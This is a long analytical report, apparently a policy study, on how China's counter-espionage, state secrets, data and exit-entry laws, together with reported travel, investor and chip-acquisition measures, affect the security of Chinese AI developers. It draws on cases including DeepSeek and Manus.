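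State security organs can inspect an organisation when they find a risk, receive a tip or are asked for help by the organisation, or because of "other needs" of counter-espionage work. This last ground is so broad that the others hardly limit their power to inspect. Once a city-level head approves the inspection, officers can question staff, read documents, examine devices and test the network on site or remotely. They must give advance notice of a remote test's time and scope. During a technical check, they can order the organisation to isolate, dismantle or stop using a system.

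If the organisation has neglected its duties, it must fix the problem by a set deadline and report back. Officers check the result within fifteen working days. If they are still dissatisfied, they can interview the people responsible and inform the authority above the organisation.

The organisation pays for most of this. The provisions offer no state funding for the equipment they require key units to have. Nothing in them suggests, however, that a lab pays for the officers' advice or testing. A key unit's security budget would therefore include some spending that the state requires, but not the cost of the state's own work.

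### State secrets and work secrets

China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024, and the changes took effect on 1 May. The opening articles, translated in LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), define state secrets as matters that have a vital bearing on national security and interests and that officials have identified through a legal procedure. Science and technology is one of the fields the law lists.

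An AI company can't decide on its own that its model is a state secret. The Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) shows that central and provincial bodies, and organisations they authorise, can classify matters at all three levels of secrecy, while city-level bodies can use only the lower two. Anyone who carries out work that another body has classified must classify the results to match. If a developer adapts a model for the military using secret data, that model would therefore probably become a state secret. The developer's commercial chatbot model probably wouldn't, unless an authority decided to classify it.

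Training methods could qualify too. The law protects "matters" and not only files, so it can cover a technique that exists mainly in a researcher's memory. It also covers data that become secret only when combined, which might include a training set made of individually harmless records.

Classifying a model as secret would greatly change a lab's daily work. Computers that hold the secret must meet official standards, pass an inspection before use and undergo regular risk assessments. Staff need vetting and approval to travel abroad. For a period after they leave their posts, rules restrict which jobs they can take and whether they can leave the country. The travel restriction for former staff was new in 2024, as was a promise of compensation for staff whose rights are harmed. For a company that normally publishes its weights, the largest change would be that it couldn't publish the classified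 model.

Organisations that handle state secrets must include the cost of protecting them in their own annual budgets. Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* (2024) lists this rule among the highlights of the revision.

The 2024 revision also introduced "work secrets", information that isn't a state secret but could have adverse effects if disclosed. Article 64 requires government bodies and organisations involved with state secrets to protect any such information that they produce or obtain in carrying out their functions. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* warns that the law doesn't define the term clearly.

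Geotechnopolit's *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* calls the alarm over Article 64 exaggerated. It compares work secrets to the American category of controlled unclassified information and argues that they mainly concern government staff. This seems right for a private developer's ordinary models and methods. The likelier work secrets at such a company are documents related to a government project, such as an agency's test results for a model or its plans for using it. A company holding such documents would have to restrict who sees them, under separate rules that the law leaves for later.

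### Core data and requests from foreign authorities

The Data Security Law sorts data by the harm their loss or misuse would cause. DigiChina's translation of Article 21 defines core data as data related to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Regions and government departments draw up catalogues of a lower class, "important data".

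Weights are probably data legally, so an authority could place those of a strategically valuable model in the core class, along with written methods and source code. Unwritten know-how is harder to include because the law covers only recorded information. The article doesn't mention AI models, and its wording is too general to show which class a commercial model belongs in.

A developer whose weights became core data would face stricter management and much larger penalties. Breaking the core-data rules in a way that endangers national interests brings a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan (about $290,000 to $1.5 million) and possibly the loss of business licences. The practical requirements of the stricter management are still unsettled. Rules on security assessments took effect on 20 August 2026, but they leave core data mostly to separate rules that the authorities have yet to specify,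 according to The National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026).

Under the new rules, a company that handles important data must assess its security at least once a year and send the report to its regulator, and the authorities share these reports with the state security organs. The Data Security Law requires the reports to describe what data the company handles, the threats to that data and how the company deals with them. If a lab's weights counted as important data, the MSS could learn a lot about the lab's defences without inspecting it in person.

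Article 36 of the Data Security Law, by contrast, requires no designation. It bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. This covers weights, training code and user conversations stored on servers in China. If an American court ordered a Chinese developer to hand over its training code in a copyright case, the developer would have to ask Beijing first. It could face penalties in China for complying without approval or in the United States for refusing.

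The article protects a lab from foreign legal demands but not from theft. It also gives Chinese officials a say in the lab's foreign lawsuits. It doesn't cover data the lab stores on servers abroad.

Private companies now also have a simpler protection. China's market regulator extended its trade secret rules to data and algorithms from 1 June 2026, The Straits Times reported in *China adds data and AI to trade secret rules to block leaks*. These rules fit unreleased weights and methods much better than the national security categories do. They require companies to limit file access by employee rank and to track user activity. The regulator also opened a month-long enforcement campaign that included AI. It promised to act against "malicious poaching" and against employees who take secrets to a new job.

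### Why inspection gives access

Suppose a state security bureau suspects a foreign service of hiding an implant, software or hardware that gives an intruder lasting access, in a lab's training cluster. To find it, the bureau's specialists would need to see the network's layout, which programs are running and who holds administrator accounts. They would probably also have to examine the machines that store the weights, since a spy would most want access to those. The specialists could easily miss the implant if the lab withheld this access, but by the end of the search the bureau would know where the lab keeps its most valuable files and which defences are weak.

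This overlap is the most important feature of the Chinese system for an AI developer. A developer in China can't choose its state security bureau or turn away its inspectors. A lab that hires a private security firm also has to open its systems, but it can choose the firm, limit the work by contract and sue if something goes wrong.

Chinese law treats examining equipment and obtaining data as separate powers. Article 11 of the Counter-Espionage Law allows officers to use what they learn only for counter-espionage work. They must keep trade secrets confidential and risk punishment if they disclose them. These rules should deter an officer from selling a lab's methods to a competitor. They protect the lab less from the bureau itself, since the same official can approve both the examination and the copying. Officers who learn during an inspection where the model weights are stored could also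 return with a request under the National Intelligence Law, and the lab would struggle to prove that they had misused the inspection.

It is less certain that officers can leave equipment behind. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2021 that the new provisions let state security staff install devices where needed. In the Northwestern Polytechnical University translation, the articles on inspection let officers test with specialised equipment and order the removal of devices, but don't plainly allow them to leave devices installed. Article 44 of the Counter-Espionage Law provides a clearer basis, because it lets officers set up equipment in buildings they have requisitioned, though they must restore the buildings afterwards.

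The police, like the MSS, can inspect companies. Police rules in force since 1 October 2026 allow remote penetration tests, in which officers try to break into a network to find its flaws, with three days' notice. According to Hunton's *China Issues New Rules on Cyberspace Security Inspection* (2026), the police must share the findings with the local internet regulator and the industry regulator. The inspection is free for companies, but it leaves descriptions of their weaknesses in several government offices, and a foreign intelligence service that broke into any of those offices could use them. Companies that have already had a security incident get priority for inspection, which may make some managers slower to report the next one.

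### Compliance cost or real defence

Lawyers who advise companies tend to treat these laws as a burden. Morgan Lewis' *China’s New ‘Anti-Espionage Law’ Raises Complex Compliance Issues for Multinational Corporations* (2023) stresses the broad criteria for espionage and the extensive powers of investigation. It is aimed at foreign multinationals, but much of the argument also applies to a Chinese AI lab. Training sessions, commitment letters and travel interviews take up researchers' time. Competent labs already limit access to their model weights. Good paperwork can satisfy an inspector even when a lab is careless, especially if the main penalty is a talk with its managers. Fear of an espionage charge may also discourage the foreign contacts that researchers learn from.

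Much of the regime may also have little effect on ordinary developers. The 2024 changes to the State Secrets Law mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*.

There is little evidence that the duties work. *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision* (Liu, 2024), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, claims that the agencies stopped a number of foreign operations in the revised law's first year, including one by Britain's MI6. Even if this is true, the agencies might have stopped them through ordinary detective work, without help from companies' precautions.

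The argument that these laws do protect developers rests on how well the duties match the threat. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on protecting AI methods worried most about staff, and the key-unit rules concentrate on hiring, foreign contacts and travel. RAND's higher security levels call for similar measures. The state also provides some protection that developers cannot buy, above all warnings based on intelligence and the power to stop someone from leaving the country.

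The argument that these laws are a burden is therefore stronger for an ordinary developer, which has to write policies and train staff but may never receive a useful warning. For a key unit that a foreign intelligence service is targeting, the state's help could plausibly stop attacks that the lab would miss. How often it does so depends on the skill of the local bureau, which no statute can guarantee. Inspectors would also get a closer view of that lab's systems than of an ordinary developer's.

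## What the ministry says it does for AI, checked against known incidents

The Ministry of State Security tells the public about its work on AI mostly through articles and warnings. The most important recent one is a signed article by the minister, Chen Yixin. A magazine run by China's internet regulator posted it on 13 September 2026 and printed it in its eighth issue of the year, according to *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong financial news service 經濟通.

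### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen opens with policy, calling AI the main arena of global technological competition and making security a baseline requirement for developing it (English version by Cowhig, *2026*, 2026). He then numbers six risks, in the text published by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 as *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists these without numbers and separates espionage from data protection, which makes the list look longer than it is. The right-hand column below is an inference about how each risk concerns a Chinese AI developer.

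| Risk, in Chen's order | What he points to | The developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces that use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply | A company to supervise, because its products could make such content |
| Cyberattack and defence | American models that find software flaws and speed up the writing of malware | A possible target |
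| Theft and leaks of secrets | Foreign agencies that gather data with AI, and Chinese users who send data to foreign AI products | A holder of secrets, with staff who may be careless |
| Unequal technological development | Trade blacklists, export controls and closed-source models | A customer that can't buy the best chips |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and laws that lag behind the technology | A company to regulate |
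| Warfare | The use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | A possible military supplier |

Only the third risk is about stealing secrets. Chen writes that foreign intelligence agencies use web crawlers, data mining and profiling to collect important state data, trade secrets and personal information. These methods work best on information that is already exposed. They would not give an intruder access to unreleased weights on a closed network, although profiling could help a foreign service choose which engineer to approach. Chen doesn't discuss recruited employees or model theft in this part of the article, even though the ministry's own rules for key units concentrate on staff.

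Chen devotes more of the passage to leaks by users. He writes that some people in China send sensitive information abroad by processing it with foreign AI products. He also criticises open-source agent tools, which carry out tasks on a user's computer, such as one nicknamed "Lobster" that became popular in China in early 2026. He says outsiders could take remote control of the devices that run these tools.

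Under the second risk, Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He argues that such models put China's critical information infrastructure at risk by making hacking cheaper and faster. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen doesn't accuse anyone of using either model against China.

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a similar warning in June. Martin adds that reports of software flaws have since reached record numbers, but attacks have not risen to match so far. One of the better examples of Chen's point came from China. Days before he published, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the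 operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If students can do this, AI labs have to worry about far more people than the foreign intelligence services the MSS exists to catch.

### What Chen proposes

*陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that Chen's first proposal is for the Communist Party to keep control of the internet and of data. He then calls for closer cooperation between government departments, a national platform for supervising AI security, more research on chips and software, and laws that cover AI research, development, use and oversight.

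Of Chen's proposals, the closest to a service for companies is a promise of advice. *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报, reports that the authorities would study new technologies, close loopholes quickly and regularly publish guides to help companies and government departments prevent security risks. A guide could help a small developer with no security team, but a leading lab would probably know most of its contents already. The press accounts of his proposals mention nothing more specific, such as a team that labs could call after a break-in, background checks on request, or private warnings that a foreign service has targeted a particular company. State security organs can already give warnings and advice under the 2021 counter-espionage rules, so labs may receive them, but Chen's article is poor evidence that they do.

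The supervision platform might give developers something more useful if it passed on early warnings. Its value would depend on what companies had to submit. Collecting incident reports and model details from every lab would give officials a good view of the industry, but this data could be stolen, just as the police's inspection findings could, and a single theft could expose many labs. It is unclear from the accounts of Chen's article who would run the platform and who would have to connect to it.

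Chen's article may treat AI companies mainly as a sector to govern because of where it was published. He wrote it for the internet regulator's magazine, and a day later the regulator released a new version of its framework for governing AI. The article still shows how the minister ranks the dangers, and infiltration of AI labs by foreign spies is not prominent among them.

### The warning about relay services

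The ministry had given more practical advice three months earlier, in a WeChat notice posted on 8 June 2026. The notice was about "AI relay services", intermediaries that let Chinese programmers use many models, including foreign ones, through a single interface. Jiang (2026) reports in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that demand for these services is growing because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially serves users in mainland China.

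Everything a user types to a model through a relay passes through the relay operator's servers. The ministry said that some operators lacked proper qualifications and had weak security, and that some stored user data without adequate encryption, so it could leak or be sold. It advised people to choose authorised platforms and protect user data.

The notice's advice is sound for an AI lab. An engineer who pastes unreleased training code into Claude through a cheap relay service gives it to an unknown middleman and then to an American competitor, without any foreign spy being involved. A lab can prevent this cheaply with a rule and a network filter. The notice also serves the state's wider wish to keep data inside China, but the risk is still real.

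The ministry based the warning on a type of service, not a case of espionage. It does not appear to have published any case that names a Chinese AI company as the victim of foreign spies. Its case stories usually leave out the company's name, so an AI firm could be the victim in one of them.

### Help with chips

The ministry may be helping AI companies get advanced chips, which they want more than security advice. *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* (Buckley and Barnes, *New York Times*, November 2026) reported that the ministry had made it a priority to acquire these chips and gather intelligence about them. AI developers need them to train and run large models, and since late 2022 the United States has barred Nvidia, the leading maker, from selling its most advanced ones directly to China.

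According to the report, Chen created a team, reporting to him personally, to do "counter-blockade" work, which means getting around the export controls of the United States and its allies. The team helps Chinese companies acquire chips and smuggle them into China, and collects intelligence on the chip industry and its supply chains. The campaign has run for at least two years. The Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission coordinates the wider national effort.

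Buckley and Barnes attribute the account of the team to anonymous current and former security and intelligence officials from governments outside China, in Asia, Europe and the United States. These officials may well have seen good intelligence, but their governments also have a stake in the story. That same week, the Trump administration said it would go ahead with a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

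Chen's public writing supports part of the account. In April 2026 he called in a party journal for a deeper "struggle against blockades" and for progress in AI, and urged a focus on technologies that "cannot be obtained by asking, buying or pleading". *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, a 2024 article by Chen that the American think tank CSIS summarises, already stressed technological self-reliance and better defences against sanctions. It is therefore well established that the ministry treats export controls as its business, but the claims that the team exists and took part in smuggling rest on the anonymous officials.

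In the best-known case linked to the campaign, US officials allege that Alice Huang, founder of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, worked with the ministry to spy on Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang. China calls the espionage claims "pure fabrication", and she has not responded to requests for comment. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented computing capacity to Chinese companies, and US authorities are investigating it for smuggling. Buckley and Barnes write that her exact role in the ministry's chip effort remains unclear. An earlier *New York Times* investigation traced about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding through companies associated with her family or business associates. Business Standard's *China's intelligence arm ran campaign to acquire advanced AI chips* notes that the research did not establish whether China's military had used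 the computing power.

If the account of the team is right, a developer that refuses the ministry risks more than the small legal fine for refusing a request for data. A lab that can't buy enough chips legally could lose its supply if a friendly official stopped helping. The new American rule on data centres abroad would make that help more valuable by closing off one of the alternatives. The ministry would also know if a lab had accepted smuggled chips, and the United States could punish the lab if that came out.

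Smuggled chips may attract spies, because American agencies trying to stop the trade have a reason to watch the companies that buy them. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. A tracker is much simpler than an implant that copies data, but a lab that buys hardware through several middlemen can't be sure what someone added on the way.

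Staff may sometimes help the ministry without knowing it. Alex Joske, a consultant who studies Chinese intelligence, told the *New York Times* that the MSS is comfortable using businesses as cover and running people as sources without telling them who they work for. An employee who arranges a chip purchase, or describes a foreign supplier to a helpful business contact, might be serving as such a source without his employer's knowledge.

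### American operations against Chinese technology companies

The ministry's claim that foreign services threaten Chinese companies is well supported in at least one case. In March 2014, the *New York Times* and the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had run an operation against Huawei. They relied on classified documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked.

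In an operation called Shotgiant, the NSA broke into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen and monitored company executives' communications. Its aims included finding out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military and learning Huawei's technology well enough to spy on foreign customers who used its equipment. According to *Der Spiegel*, the NSA obtained some of the company's internal email and the source code of some products. The US government replied that it does not pass stolen commercial secrets to American companies.

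This case matters more to an AI developer than any speech by Chen because the evidence is the attacker's own documents. They show that an American agency was willing to break into a private Chinese technology company and able to take its source code. Similar motives could apply to AI developers, since American intelligence would want to know how good an unreleased Chinese model is, whether the military uses it and which foreign users send it sensitive questions.

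The evidence is old, though, and Huawei was an unusual target. Its equipment carried other countries' communications, so breaking into the company could help an intruder reach those too. A chatbot company with many foreign users offers some of the same opportunity, but a lab that mainly publishes models for others to run offers much less.

In December 2024, CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response centre, said it suspected American intelligence agencies of attacking a research institute for advanced materials and a large company in smart energy and digital information. In January 2025 it published technical reports on both cases. It said the intruders at the institute had exploited a flaw in document-security software and used the software's update function to put malware on more than 270 computers. CNCERT also published internet addresses that the attackers had used, and said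 the attackers were active during the American working day.

These details make it plausible that someone did break in, but they are weak evidence of who it was. The attackers were routing their traffic through machines in other countries, and the addresses belonged to those machines. Any competent group can also choose when it works. To test the attribution, outside investigators would need the malware and records from the victims' networks.

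In April 2025, police in the north-eastern city of Harbin named three alleged NSA employees whom they blamed for cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. They said the same three had taken part in attacks on Huawei. The police didn't publish evidence that would let outsiders connect the three to the intrusions.

The MSS made the most detailed claim itself in October 2025, when it said that the NSA had spent years attacking the National Time Service Center, the institute in Xi'an that keeps China's standard time. According to the MSS, the NSA began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to take data from employees' phones, then used stolen login details to get into the centre's computers. An accompanying technical report listed 42 hacking tools. This is better evidence than the earlier notices offered, though the tools' link to the NSA still rests mainly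 on Chinese analysis.

None of these accusations identifies an AI developer as the victim. There is also no public record of a foreign intelligence service stealing weights, training code or methods from a Chinese AI company. A successful theft would probably stay secret, because the thief would hide it and the victim might never notice. Chinese developers also publish many of their models and describe many of their methods in papers, which gives foreign services less reason to steal. A cautious reading is that leading Chinese labs face a real threat from American intelligence, but that nobody outside the agencies knows how often it leads to an operation.

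Good counterintelligence could explain the absence of known thefts, but so could undetected theft or a lack of foreign interest, so this evidence doesn't show that the ministry deserves the credit.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek's experience in January 2025 is a more direct test of what the state did for a developer under pressure. The company released its R1 model on 20 January, and within a week its app was among the most downloaded in the world. On 27 January it temporarily limited new registrations, citing "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services.

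XLab, a research unit of the Chinese security company QAX, tracked the attacks from outside. It described floods of traffic meant to overwhelm DeepSeek's servers. These grew heavier in the last days of the month, when attackers added two botnets, or networks of hijacked devices. QAX also reported password-guessing attempts from internet addresses in the United States. State media covered the addresses heavily, but they are weak evidence of who was responsible because attackers often rent hijacked machines in other countries. Flooding a website is also an unusual method for espionage because it draws attention.

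The publicly visible help came from security companies. QAX published its findings on the attacks, and Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security firm 360, offered DeepSeek his company's support. State and private help are not clearly separate here, because a state-owned electronics group is a major shareholder in QAX. There is no public account of the MSS helping DeepSeek respond. The ministry may have helped quietly, but the police or the internet regulator were at least as likely to handle such an attack.

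While the attacks were going on, DeepSeek had left one of its own databases open to anyone on the internet, with no password. Researchers at Wiz, an American cloud security company, found it within minutes of starting to look and described it on 29 January. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories in plain text, secret keys for software access and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz said an outsider could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek closed the database quickly after Wiz got in touch, but Wiz's technology chief thought others had probably found it too.

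The Chinese state press blamed attackers for that month's trouble. China Daily's *Strong AI security firewall of legal protections must be built* (2025), an editorial of 7 February, attributed interruptions to DeepSeek's service and "data leakage" to increasingly intense attacks, and concluded that AI companies needed better legal protection. If the leak it meant was the open database, that conclusion does not address the cause, because nobody had to attack anything to read the records.

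Setting a password on a database is one of the most basic tasks in computer security. A company that gets this wrong hasn't reliably reached even SL1, RAND's lowest security level, on the affected machine. Chinese law already required DeepSeek to protect its users' data, and state security organs had the power to inspect its network. Neither prevented the mistake, and an American company found it first.

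Wiz found exposed logs and chats but did not explore what else an intruder could reach, so its findings do not show that DeepSeek's model weights were equally exposed. Labs usually keep weights on separate systems, which a company can guard well even if a small team forgets about a logging server. The secret keys in the logs might have helped an intruder move further into the network, but Wiz did not test this. Most of DeepSeek's important weights were already public, so the worst losses would have been users' conversations and anything that revealed unpublished work.

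The timing also limits what the case shows. Until January 2025 DeepSeek was a small company little known outside the AI industry, and the state security organs may have had little reason to give it special attention. The case therefore shows what protection a rising developer had before officials began to treat it as a national asset. It is harder to say whether a leading lab gets better protection now. Chen mentions no breach at a Chinese AI developer among his six risks, either from January 2025 or from the following twenty months.

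## Reported controls on AI staff, investors and models, 2025-2026

Chen says little in his article about staff at AI labs. Since early 2025, however, journalists have reported controls on the labs' staff, investors and models. Most of the reports rely on unnamed sources who spoke only of "authorities" or "government agencies". Beijing has published the texts of some controls, so readers can check part of the reporting.

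### Travel advice and DeepSeek's passports

On 28 February 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and, on their return, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met. According to the Reuters summary in the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, the Journal's sources said officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress. The sources said officials also feared that the United States would have an executive detained as a bargaining chip, as they believed it had done when Canada held a Huawei executive at Washington's request.

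The *Journal* also reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that February, and that another founder had cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. The cancelled trip is better evidence of state control, since Liang may have had his own reasons for declining.

Avoiding the United States protects a researcher from detention there. It also makes recruitment by foreign intelligence harder, because an officer can meet a researcher much more safely in California than in Hangzhou. It reduces the careless talk at conferences that worried the experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, but people can still approach the researcher online.

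The debriefings protect the lab by giving counterintelligence officers a chance to recognise recruitment attempts, for example when an engineer mentions an oddly generous consulting offer. The state can also use them to collect foreign intelligence. The engineer may tell the officers what researchers at an American lab are working on and which of them seem unhappy there, which would help a service that wants to recruit those researchers.

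In March 2025, unnamed insiders said that DeepSeek employees who worked on its AI models had to hand in their passports and could no longer travel abroad freely, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. The company had about 130 employees at the time, but it is unclear how many were affected or whether DeepSeek or the government ordered the restrictions.

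If DeepSeek decided on its own to hold the passports, this was a very cheap form of lab-funded security. If officials told it to, the company was administering state-supplied protection, which gave the state a say over its employees' private trips. Either way, an engineer who has copied unreleased weights can't leave the country immediately, and a foreign competitor can't easily fly him out for an interview. Holding passports does much less to prevent the loss of methods, since an engineer can explain a training technique in a video call.

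### Investors and the Manus case

According to the same report, officials in Zhejiang province were screening potential investors in DeepSeek before allowing them to meet the company's management, apparently to prevent leaks and unauthorised acquisitions. RAND lists investor vetting among its SL4 measures. Investors may learn about unreleased models in meetings, and those with large stakes can ask for more information. Provincial officials may be able to check investors against intelligence that a start-up lacks. Through the screening, they also learn about the company's funding plans and can decide whom its founders meet.

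About a year later, in late April 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central economic planning agency, and several other agencies told AI companies including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American capital in new funding rounds unless they had prior clearance. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports this without giving a source. A lab that can't raise money abroad will depend more on domestic investors, some of them state-backed, so the rule may increase officials' influence over much more than who sees the lab's secrets.

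Beijing intervened most forcefully in the sale of Manus, an AI agent made by Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in Beijing in 2022. AFP's *Caught between great powers* (2026) reports that in mid-2025 the company laid off dozens of staff in China, moved its core personnel to Singapore and blocked Chinese users. A source with knowledge of the company told AFP that the main reason for the move was an American investigation into one of its investors, Benchmark Capital. In December, Meta announced that it had bought the company, reportedly for $2 billion.

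In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that China had stopped two Manus co-founders from leaving the country while it reviewed the purchase. In April, the NDRC announced that it had prohibited the foreign investment and required the parties to withdraw from the deal, under 2021 measures for reviewing foreign investments on national security grounds. Butterfly Effect was still registered as a company in China, which gave the agency legal power over a business run from Singapore.

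Meta complied slowly. It barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems from the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* reports that Manus said on 11 August that it would soon be independent again and that it had to delete some user data generated since the acquisition on 29 December.

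The order closed off acquisition as a way for a foreign company to lawfully obtain a team, its code and its know-how all at once. A lab's internal security cannot prevent such a sale if the owners want it. But Manus had belonged to Meta for about five months before Meta cut it off, which was long enough for Meta's engineers to learn a good deal, and the order could not reverse that. The case probably did more to deter future sales than to recover any code or know-how from Meta.

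In the Manus case, the Chinese state claimed more authority than it had in earlier measures. It vetoed a sale by a company that had moved its operations abroad, and the reported exit bans gave officials leverage over founders whose business was in another country. The bans' influence on the result is hard to judge, because the NDRC's order might have been enough on its own. None of the reports describes officials taking Manus's code or user data.

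### Approval before travel

Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies had begun to require some AI professionals at private firms, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, to obtain approval before going abroad. Those affected included start-up founders, researchers and executives, according to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter but didn't say how many. Previously, some engineers had to report their trips but didn't necessarily need permission.

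China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, leading university researchers and executives of state firms. The new rule extended these restrictions to private companies. Officials were also choosing people for their importance to the country, not only for their rank or employer. Bloomberg's sources couldn't say how many people the rule would cover.

The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that researchers at several private firms were now surrendering their passports. The Bloomberg report mentions held passports only at state-owned enterprises. The evidence that private AI labs hold staff passports therefore still comes mainly from the DeepSeek case, which The Next Web also dates a year too late.

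An approval rule gives more protection than advice because officials can refuse a trip that looks dangerous. They could stop an engineer from attending a conference where they know a foreign intelligence service will be active, without telling the lab how they know. The rule also lets the state veto trips for job interviews, research visits and holidays, and gives it advance notice of each itinerary. The state's list of important people creates a new risk, because a foreign intelligence service that stole it would learn whom to recruit and how valuable the Chinese government considers each person.

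On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need approval from Beijing, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Two of Bloomberg's sources said departments had already notified several people. It was unclear whether the families of everyone on the list had to comply.

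The rule has a plausible security purpose. A founder whose family has settled abroad has less reason to return, and a foreign intelligence service can offer help to relatives it can reach, or threaten them. But the rule also gives the state leverage over the founder. He may feel unable to refuse a request from officials who decide whether his daughter can study overseas, and if he travels alone, his family's presence in China makes his return more likely. The only purpose Bloomberg's sources described was keeping know-how from reaching the United States, so this leverage is an inference from how the rule would work.

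### The exit and entry regulations

On 31 July 2026, China's cabinet, the State Council, published rules on leaving and entering the country. Premier Li Qiang had signed them on 22 July as Decree 841, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026), and they have been in force since 15 September. Bloomberg treats the rules as separate from the approval lists, and their text supports this.

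Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (Sinocism's bilingual version, 2026) gives authorities three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving the country.

| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the detention ends |
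| Illegal or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | The relevant State Council department, or the person's provincial government after a check by a diplomatic mission or another body | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| Breaking rules on export control, technology transfer and similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another relevant State Council department | None stated |

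The technology ground matters most to AI staff and is the only one without a time limit. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that it requires an actual violation and that authorities can't use it against people just because of their job or employer. Officials put people on the approval lists, however, because they are important. The regulation therefore can't easily be the legal basis for the lists, and none of the reports names another.

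The National Immigration Administration gave a similar assurance on the day the rules took effect, telling Global Times that they did not generally tighten travel and would not affect ordinary tourism, study or business (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026). An unnamed professor at the police university added that the technology ground applies only when there is both a violation and a possible danger.

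CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information, reads the rules more broadly. It thinks Article 4 gives a clear legal basis for exit bans like those in the Manus case, even where nobody has broken a specific export-control rule. The wording doesn't seem to go that far. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore makes the more modest objection that officials can define security offences vaguely and adjust them easily, so outsiders will learn how far the rules reach only from actual cases.

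The violation requirement protects engineers less than it appears to. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether cloud storage, remote access or a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. If a conversation could count, a researcher might break the rules by answering a detailed question after a talk. Officials would then have grounds for a ban if they thought the answer might endanger technological security.

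Article 6 requires the deciding authority to give the person written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and avenues of redress. The authority can skip this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A person who gets no notice might learn of a ban only at the airport, and would struggle to appeal without knowing the alleged grounds. Article 6 doesn't create an appeal procedure, so the value of the redress it mentions depends on other laws.

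Such a ban can stop a suspected leaker from taking his knowledge to a foreign employer. But by then he has already broken a rule and may have passed the technology on, so the regulation protects secrets mostly by deterring others. It also gives the state some access to information. Under Article 3, immigration officers checking the reason for a trip can ask for relevant documents and electronic data, and travellers must cooperate. A researcher on his way to a conference might have to show his correspondence with the foreign host.

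### Limits on models and a possible offence of AI theft

In July 2026, Reuters reported that officials were also considering controls on the models themselves. Three people familiar with the discussions said authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai over the previous month to discuss limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce led the meetings and NDRC officials attended.

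Two sources said the limits under discussion covered both closed models and more open ones, and two said they might apply only to future models. One source said officials had discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under China's national security law, and had also discussed new restrictions on who could fund AI start-ups.

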